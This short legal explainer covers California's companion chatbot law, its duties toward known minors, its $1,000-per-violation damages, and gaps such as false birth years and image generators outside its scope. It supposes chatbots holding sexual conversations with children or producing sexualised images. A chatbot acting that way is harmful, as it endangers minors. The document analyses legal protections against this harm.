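California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires a company that knows a user is a minor to take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from producing images of sexually explicit conduct or telling the minor to engage in it. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The person suing does not have to show that the injury was substantial or that the harm outweighed the chatbot's benefits.

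The law leaves several gaps. A company may not know that a user is a minor if the child entered a false birth year. A chatbot could hold a sexual conversation with a child without directly telling the child to do anything. An image generator that can't hold a conversation is probably not a companion chatbot, so the law would not help a child who typed "car accident" into one and got a picture of a woman in her underwear.
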